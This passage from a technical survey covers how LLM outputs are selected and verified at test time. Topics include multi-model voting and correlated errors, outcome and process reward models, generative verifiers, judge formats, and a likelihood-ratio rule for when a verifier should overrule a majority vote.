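
A bigger difficulty is that some of the panel's advantage over Qwen's own vote comes from including better models. When the four models simply answered the 2024 AIME and voted, they scored 70.0%, although a perfect selector could have got only 56.7% from Qwen's pool. The panel was solving problems that Qwen had failed 12 times, and removing Qwen raised the panel's score to about 77%.

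A fairer test in the study compares panels of two to four different models with the same number of samples from one model, averaged over the four models so that accuracy is equal. On the 2024 AIME, the mixed panels were ahead by 12.5 to 16.7 points. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. The test therefore shows a clear benefit from different errors only on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

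The GPQA results also need care because the models may have had to answer without options. The paper describes a four-option test marked by letter, on which guessing would score 25% and voting scored only 33.3%, but the wrong answers it analyses are free text, such as the enthalpy above.

The study also reports that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. The panel is therefore more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best on a task, since anyone who does know might do better using that model alone.

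### Shared errors in law and other fields

A majority vote can score below the best model when the models differ widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, whose accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the four best models, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

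Voting scored almost ten points higher than a model picked at random would on average (0.746), and it beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received or to a ruling from after their training, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself, so not every shared failure was a misconception.

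Larger comparisons find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if they shared a developer or an architecture. Agreement on errors was also higher between more accurate models, which can limit how well voting corrects errors in a panel of the strongest models.

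Pairwise figures can also understate how often a whole panel fails. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, all three could still fail together on a quarter of questions, or on none. Chen (2026) measured the joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. No vote among these models could solve any of those problems. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single one on tasks with checkable answers.

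Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same one is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

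Accuracy should come before family when choosing a second model. If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors, where both models are wrong, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers that extract a verdict from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

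### Signs of a shared error

With labelled problems, a developer can compare how often the whole panel is wrong with the product of the members' individual error rates. In the three-model example above, all three models fail together on 15% of problems, while independent errors would give 2.7%. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses this comparison to test panels of judges on claims with planted errors. To check whether an excess of unanimous errors is more than chance, it repeatedly shuffles the judges' decisions and counts the shuffles in which the panel is unanimously wrong at least as often as the real one.

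Contradictions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

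Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is an easy way to test whether sampled answers agree because of an option's content or its position. Ding found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain positions. A vote that follows an option's letter is not evidence that the option is correct.

### Remedies with some evidence

Adding a second model, even a weaker one, can change the most common answer from wrong to right. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. If a second model gives that wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 40%, an equal mixture puts the correct answer ahead by 40% to 35%. Komiyama and colleagues choose the mixing weights that put the correct answer ahead on as many training problems as possible. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-20b levelled off at 90.0% and a weaker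 Nemotron model at 73.0%, while the best mixture reached 93.3%. That gain is one problem out of 30, and the weights were tuned on the same 30 problems. When they tuned weights for 165 sets of three models on the 2024 AIME, the mixture matched or beat its best member on the 2025 AIME in 106 cases. Using different prompts for the same model is a weaker substitute and did not reliably help on AIMO 3.

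**Abstention.** A system can decline to answer, or ask for help, when the panel disagrees. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the four models were unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. Accepting answers with at least three of the four votes raised the share answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 70.2% of the time, because all four models sometimes gave the same wrong answer. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time, and the panel was unanimous on only 13% of questions.

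Disagreement can also be used to decide when to make more model calls. The same study first asked two models and used the full panel only if their answers differed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on all five benchmarks tested, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA instead of four.

Iwase and colleagues reweight a single model's votes by what they call prefix consistency. They cut each solution off after 75% of its length, let the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66.0% of its correct answers but only 22.3% of its wrong ones. All five models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks, though for one model on the science problems the difference was only 45.0% to 37.5%.

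In the vote, an answer that appears in both the original and the new ending gets full weight, and an answer that appears in only one of them gets less. With two possible answers, a pair that disagrees adds the same weight to each side, so only the reproduced answers matter. If the correct answer has probability $\pi$, and the model reproduces correct and wrong answers at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$, a large enough vote returns the correct one when

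$$\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

When 66.0% of correct answers and 22.3% of wrong answers are reproduced, the correct answer wins if more than 25% of solutions are correct, compared with 50% in an ordinary vote. If four solutions in ten are correct, an average of 2.6 correct answers and 1.3 wrong ones are reproduced, so the correct answer wins even though it would lose an ordinary vote. The 25% threshold is too low for the hardest problems, because models reproduce correct answers less often on problems they rarely solve.

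Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the new method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to get 99% of the way from single-sample accuracy to the voting plateau. The saving reached 21 times for gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, but extra tokens add little accuracy that close to the plateau. Ordinary voting needed 2.5 million tokens per problem to get 99% of the way and only 107,000 to get 90%. At 90%, the new method saved about half the tokens.

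Gains in final accuracy were smaller. With 5 million tokens per problem, a version of the method scored 50.3% on those science problems, against the voting plateau of 50.0%. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.0% with the method against 90.0% with voting, and Ministral3-14B scored 61.6% against 57.6%, a gain of about one problem in each case. Regeneration also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 62% of its wrong answers, nearly three times the rate on the science problems.

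## Scoring: reward models, generative verifiers and judges

How often a verifier picks a correct solution depends largely on its training labels and on how it turns its judgements into a single score.

### Outcome reward models

To train their small outcome reward model, Montgomery and colleagues sampled one solution from each of ten models for each of 32,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They labelled each solution right or wrong by checking its final answer with symbolic algebra. They dropped problems whose ten solutions were all right or all wrong, because there was no contrast between right and wrong solutions to learn from, and trained on 11,420 groups of solutions.

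They started from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which computes a logit for every token, with a small network that outputs one score $r$. For a problem with a set $C$ of correct solutions and a set $W$ of wrong ones, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C||W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W} \ln \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\overline{r^2}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

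Three correct and seven wrong solutions make 21 pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the correct solution scores one point above the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below, so training mostly corrects pairs in the wrong order. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the first term, so the second term penalises the average squared score to keep the scores close to zero.

Many outcome models instead learn from one solution at a time, by predicting the probability that it is correct. Such a model can reduce its loss by recognising hard problems, since most solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Recognising hard problems does not help the model choose between two solutions to the same problem, and it does not reduce the ranking loss.

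Outcome labels also count a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer through a mistake. ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that 521 of them contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. The share of such solutions rises from 2% on grade-school problems to 26% on the hardest set.

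### Where step labels come from

A process reward model needs a label for each step. People can write the labels, a judge model can, or a program can estimate them from rollouts, which are new endings sampled from that step onwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines two kinds of rollout label. If $K$ rollouts end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the known answer is $a^*$, then

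$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

If one rollout in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. Both labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer. This doesn't establish whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a correct step.

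Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained process models on all three kinds of label. They tested each model by its best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and by its F1 score on ProcessBench. The F1 score combines accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at recognizing error-free ones.

| Source of step labels | Solutions in training set | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
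| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model that was best at finding errors was the worst at selecting answers, though only by a point, and none of the models beat majority voting (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning doesn't raise a model's score.

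They then kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000-solution set. Their released models, trained with this filter, beat the majority vote, with the 7-billion-parameter version scoring 67.6% and the 72-billion version 69.3%. An outcome model of the larger size scored 68.9%, only 0.4 points below the process model, although the process model was far better at locating errors (an F1 of 78.3 against 38.9).

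### Turning step scores into one number

The usual rules for combining a process model's step scores are the minimum, the product and the score of the last step. Suppose three solutions to one problem have three steps each:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.51** | 0.90 |
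| C | 0.50, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.39 | **0.98** |

Each rule leads to a different choice. Ranking by the minimum step score puts A first because it has no very weak step, and ranking by the last step's score puts C first despite its doubtful start.

The product also favours short solutions. Three steps scored 0.85 each have a product of 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.60 for ten steps scored 0.95 each. The geometric mean, which takes the $T$-th root of the product for $T$ steps, removes this effect. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied both rules to the same step scores from a Qwen process model, with 32 solutions per problem. The two rules picked different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy barely differed, because the two picks usually had the same final answer. Both rules got 447 of the GSM8K problems right, and on MATH the product got 372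 and the geometric mean 369.

Zheng then deleted one step from a solution, rescored it and added the edited copy to the pool. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this changed the selection under the product more often than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. This is expected, because deleting a factor below 1 raises a product unless the remaining scores fall.

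The best rule for combining step scores seems to depend on how the training data was labelled. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, and the minimum or product for models trained on labels from people or a judge. A rollout-trained score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so the last score already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. *SPARE* (2025), which labels steps by comparing them with a reference solution, also got its best results from the last step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step beat the product only marginally. A developer can try every rule on saved scores with almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to rely on convention.

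### PRISM: training on comparisons between steps

Process reward models often mark wrong steps as correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled set, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. On PRMBench, a test of step-level errors, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model marked 69.3% of the wrong steps as correct.

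PRISM trains the model on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, the same ranking loss as before but applied to steps. Existing labels gave about 26,000 pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and uses it as the wrong next step, because it would come too early at that point. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with pairs the model already separates widely, moves on to closer ones, and leaves out pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

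PRISM cut the share of wrong steps approved from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on single steps with the enlarged data lowered approvals of wrong steps only to 67.0%, and training on comparisons without the extra pairs lowered them to 61.1%, so most of the gain required both comparisons and the added data.

The paper argues that this is a good trade because wrongly approved solutions limit best-of-$N$ permanently, whereas wrongly rejected ones only mean that it needs more samples. That holds only for a verifier that never approves a wrong solution. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions are correct, and a yes-or-no verifier approves a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $\beta$ of the correct ones. Picking at random among the approved solutions in a large pool gives an accuracy of

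$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy is 68% if the verifier rejects no correct solutions and 60% if it rejects 30% of them. For a given $p$, accuracy depends on the ratio $(1-\beta)/\alpha$. In PRISM's step-level results on PRMBench, this ratio rises from about 1.4 to 1.9, so the trade-off still looks favourable there.

On ProcessBench, PRISM finds more errors but also wrongly flags more flawless solutions. Its F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. The paper also reports gains of up to 33% for what it calls best-of-$N$, but its rule adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. This is a weighted vote, so the gains do not show how well PRISM picks a single solution.

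### Generative verifiers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained generative verifiers on critiques by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They sampled four critiques of each solution and kept those whose verdict matched the known label. The trained verifier's score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two possible verdicts, averaged over $M$ critiques:

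$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{P_m(\text{Yes})}{P_m(\text{Yes}) + P_m(\text{No})}$$

If three critiques of one solution give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the solution's score is their average, 0.6. Averaging reduces the effect of one critique missing an error that another finds, although it can't correct a mistake that every critique makes. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 critiques per solution in mathematics and ten elsewhere. Scoring eight candidates with ten critiques each requires 80 critiques, so this method takes a lot of computation.

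### Outcome and process models across 14 domains

The belief that step scoring is better than outcome scoring rests mostly on work in mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues had human step labels. Lee and colleagues tested it more widely by training four verifiers on the same base models: an outcome model and a process model that output scores directly, and a generative version of each. In mathematics, as expected, the direct process model beat the direct outcome model, and the generative verifiers beat both.

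They then used MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 domains including law, health, history and engineering. The direct process model did no better than the direct outcome model, and the generative process model was not competitive. The generative outcome model did best overall. The same pattern held when four other models wrote the solutions.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to the length of the solutions. If a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless five-step solution passes every check 90% of the time, but a flawless 30-step solution passes only 55%. They also prove that a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's does not. The proof is weak support because it assumes that an outcome model's noise is independent of length, and it treats the score as a product of step scores, whereas their direct process model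 used the minimum. In the experiments, the generative process model gained less over voting in domains with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the direct process model the correlation was only −0.06, so length does not explain its results.

Noisy labels are a more likely cause there. A language model had labelled the MMLU-Pro steps, and when Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the direct process model got much worse. The generative process model withstood the noise, but its training set kept a critique only if every step verdict matched the labels. This filter removed many long solutions and left 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome version. The model's poor results may therefore be due more to the filter than to checking steps.

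Process models also do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested them on the ProcessBench solutions of this kind and counted approving the solution as correct, while Zhang and colleagues tested similar solutions and counted finding the error as correct. Approval helps when selecting a multiple-choice answer, but it is a failure when checking a proof or a calculation that someone will reuse.

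Lee and colleagues recommend direct process models for short solutions with clean step labels, and generative outcome models for long solutions or mixed subjects if the budget allows. Their MMLU-Pro results come from one training run per verifier, so small differences between the direct models mean little.

### Judges: one answer, a pair or a list

A judge needs no further training and can score answers one at a time, compare them in pairs, or choose one from the whole list.

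| Format | Calls for $N$ answers | Calls for eight answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer at a time | $N$ | 8 |
| Every pair | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 |
| Choosing from a list | 1 | 1 |

Comparing each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first, doubles 28 calls to 56.

Scoring answers one at a time produces many ties. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 7,000 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while comparing the two answers directly produced ties 3.9% of the time. Direct comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and separate scoring captured 21.1%. For choosing the best of four answers under a token budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each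 answer once.

Ranking all the candidates in one list is much cheaper than comparing every pair. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a model ranked 15 engineering test cases in one call for $0.02, while comparing all pairs took 105 calls and cost $0.47. The two rankings matched the reference about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85. But an answer's place in the list can affect the choice. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) found that models trained to score candidates one at a time reached 62.6% on one selection task, while the best model that saw them together reached 41.6%, partly because it was sensitive to their position. When the task was choosing software tools, seeing the candidates together worked better, by less than three points.

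### Training a small model to choose

Models can also be trained to choose from a list. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to read a numbered list of solutions, reason about them and give the number of the best. They used reinforcement learning, which samples many responses and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the chosen solution was correct.

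The mathematics data came from 37,000 problems that the same model solved less than half the time. Each list had 2 to 16 solutions, with at least one correct and no more than half correct, to limit the reward for picking at random. Because the list is fixed, a program can check every solution in advance, so calculating the reward takes little compute. The table shows accuracy with eight solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is a student competition run by Harvard and MIT.

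| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Training made the small model almost as good a selector as one nearly five times its size. Its lead over voting is small on each AIME, at about half a problem out of 30, and large only on HMMT, at about three problems. The model also sees all eight final answers, so part of its skill may come from counting them. The skill transferred to a stronger solver, Qwen3-8B. On that solver's HMMT solutions, the model scored 56.3%, while voting scored 50.0% and coverage was 56.7%.

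Code was harder. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, training on code raised the small model's accuracy from 34.7% to 36.8%, while untrained Qwen3-8B reached 41.2%. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that incomplete tests made the reward noisy, because a buggy program can still pass them.

### Choosing a verifier

A verifier can look accurate on average and still pick wrong answers. Suppose it scores four solutions to an easy problem, giving the three correct ones 0.90 and the wrong one 0.92. On a hard problem, it gives the one correct solution 0.20 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. If scores above 0.5 count as approval, it judges six of the eight solutions correctly. But best-of-4 picks a wrong solution to both problems, because the verifier has mainly learned which problem is easy.

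Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing by those scores captured 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random pick. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, which is irrelevant to choosing among answers to the same prompt.

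A better measure is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one from the same pool, with ties counting half:

$$A = \frac{1}{|C||W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[r_i = r_j]\right)$$

The within-question AUROC is the average of $A$ over problems that have both right and wrong samples. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) reports it alongside best-of-$N$ results. A value of 0.5 is chance level. In the example above, $A$ is 0 on the easy problem and 0.67 on the hard one.

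A judge that ranks pairs well can still fail at best-of-$N$, because the correct solution has to beat every wrong one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified result from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at judging single pairs. Some of that drop is expected because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

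The final test should therefore be best-of-$N$ itself, on saved pools of the size that the system will use. Landesberg's recovery rate puts the result on a common scale:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the rule} - \text{accuracy of a random pick}}{\text{coverage} - \text{accuracy of a random pick}}$$

In Komiyama and colleagues' test on the 2025 AIME, voting recovered 62% of the possible gain, the better judge 45% and the reward models about 25%. Rescaling a verifier's scores without changing their order cannot increase the share of the gain it recovers.

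The pools should also come from the model that will write the answers. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four answers, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%.

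## When a verifier should overrule the vote

A system can return the majority answer by default and let a verifier replace it with a less popular answer when the evidence for that answer is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how reliable the vote is.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is correct, and $\rho(v) = p(v)/(1-p(v))$ its odds. A verifier examines the challenger and gives a verdict $E$, for example that the solution is sound. The verdict's likelihood ratio is how much likelier it is for a correct answer than for a wrong one:

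$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda$. If the challenger has $v_c$ votes and the majority answer has $v_m$, the challenger's new odds exceed the majority's odds when

$$\Lambda\,\rho(v_c) > \rho(v_m), \quad \text{or} \quad \Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues proposed this rule in November 2026 and estimated its thresholds on part of GSM8K, with four samples per problem. Answers with one, two and three votes were correct 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time, which gives odds of about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5. Overturning a 3–1 vote therefore requires a ratio above about 32, so a verifier that approves 80% of correct answers could approve at most 2.5% of wrong ones. Promoting a single-vote answer in a 2–1–1 split requires a ratio of about 10,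 and in a 2–2 tie any ratio above 1 is enough.

The rule is stricter than Bayes' theorem requires because it updates the challenger's odds but not the majority's. Two different answers can't both be right, so evidence for the challenger should also lower the majority's odds. If the verifier approves a wrong challenger equally often whichever other answer is correct, a full update compares $p(v_c)\Pr(E \mid \text{correct})$ with $p(v_m)\Pr(E \mid \text{wrong})$, and the threshold becomes $p(v_m)/p(v_c)$. That is 8.0 for a 3–1 vote and 5.3 for a 2–1–1 split. The rule's higher thresholds suit a system in which replacing a correct answer is worse than failing to fix a wrong one.

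### A stronger checker and a self-check

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule with three small solvers, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B, but used only the last two on MATH-500 and JEEBench. When a solver's four samples disagreed, a checker, either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, read one solution for each distinct answer without seeing the vote counts. It filled in a checklist for each solution, quoting the facts the solution relied on, marking whether they were used correctly, and then judging the solution sound or flawed. A program returned the answer with the most votes among those judged sound, or the majority answer if none were.

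| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Checklist, solver checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Checklist, gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Free-form judging, gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the checklist, the stronger checker scored 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points above the vote. When the solver checked its own solutions, it scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below the vote, though the JEEBench loss could be chance ($p = 0.08$). The prompt, solutions and selection program were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the checker alone, and the approval rates explain it.

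| Benchmark | Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Solver itself | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | Solver itself | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 |
| JEEBench | Solver itself | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 |
| JEEBench | gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 |

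On GSM8K, a self-check that approves the challenger and rejects the majority answer has a ratio of at most 2.3, which is too low to overturn any untied vote under either version of the rule. The solvers often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl is paid for mowing a lawn only after the first four times. The solver quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

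The verdicts of gpt-oss-120b were strong enough to overrule a 2–1–1 vote on every benchmark. For 3–1 votes, they fell short of the thresholds that the researchers re-estimated on each benchmark. Their strength was 47.5 against a threshold of 51.9 on GSM8K, and 11.8 against 27.9 on MATH-500. Yet when the model overturned 19 such votes, it corrected 15 wrong answers and replaced only 2 correct ones with wrong ones, which fits the lower thresholds of the full update better.

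A high ratio also doesn't guarantee a large gain. The ratio measures how far an approval can be trusted but doesn't account for how often the checker approves an answer. On JEEBench the checker had its highest ratio but its smallest gain, because it approved only a quarter of the correct answers. It approved nothing in 109 of the 138 cases where the vote was wrong and a correct answer was available.

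The checklist caused much of this. When the same checker read the same solutions and reasoned freely before picking one, it scored 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points higher than with the checklist and used fewer tokens. Loosening the program that read the checklist didn't help, because the checker had already called the correct solutions flawed. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why. They had designed the checklist as their main contribution, and they report its weaker performance as a negative result.

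The altered problems could have favoured gpt-oss-120b, because the researchers had also used it to screen them. On the original problems alone, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points with the checklist and 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 with free-form judging.

Restricting a weak verifier to close votes does not make up for its weakness. In the workflow-planning experiments of *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, wrongful overturns were concentrated where the majority was large, as one would expect. But when the verifier could overturn only close votes, even the best cut-off for "close", chosen after seeing the results, raised the number of correct plans only from 1,141 to 1,145. Even on close votes, the verifier's choices were hardly better than the majority's.

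### Asking the stronger model directly

Agrawal and colleagues did not test extra votes or direct answers from the judge, but their data allow a rough estimate for extra votes. Going from three samples to four added 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points. If four more samples each added as much, the vote would gain about 2.4, 5.6 and 3.6 points. Those gains would roughly match the checklist's on MATH-500 and JEEBench but fall well below those from free-form judging. The actual gains would probably be smaller, since returns usually shrink as a pool grows.

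If gpt-oss-120b had answered the problems itself, it would probably have won easily on MATH-500. Half the test consists of altered problems, and the screening had required it to solve every one of them. To match the 66.0% it reached as a judge, it would have needed to solve only about 32% of the originals. Iwase and colleagues measured it at 78.9% with a single sample on the 2025 AIME, which is harder. As a judge, it could not score above the coverage of the small models' answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which models can check others' answers, but it does not show that a developer with access to gpt-oss-120b should use it as a checker.

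As a control, Ma and Zhang compared each of the six pairings of their three models with the vote of the stronger model in the pair. No pairing reliably beat that vote. The best pairing, in which Qwen3-30B could overrule gpt-oss-20b, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +4.4.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) makes the same comparison for questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B generated eight answers per question, and a second model watched the video and chose among them. The second model also answered the questions without seeing any candidates. Some figures in the last column of the table come from subtracting the reported difference between the two results.

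| Benchmark | Verifier | Vote | Verifier selecting | Verifier answering alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 84.1% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 62.0% | 54.1% |
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9% | 51.8% | 32.5% |

On TempCompass, Muse Spark beat the vote by eight points when it saw the candidates, but it did slightly better without them, so the gain does not show that it selected well. On VRBench, the vote was best. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19.3 points from seeing the candidates, but still scored below the 55.6% expected from picking a sample at random.

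With GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes, selection beat both the majority vote and the verifier's own answers. This can happen when the two models have different knowledge. The candidates narrow the verifier's choice, and the verifier catches some of the generator's errors. However, some of the verifier's picks were not among the candidates, and when these picks get no credit, selection's lead over the vote is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

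Selection can also be worthwhile because it saves computation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had GPT-4o check solutions by the much smaller Qwen3-4B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. A random pick among the approved solutions was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o's own answers and 93.8% for Qwen3-4B alone. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check a solution and 482 to write one. The saving depends on stopping at the first approved solution, since checking all 64 samples would take about 12,000 tokens. The 193-token figure also appears to exclude the solutions GPT-4o had to read, which averaged 551 tokens each.

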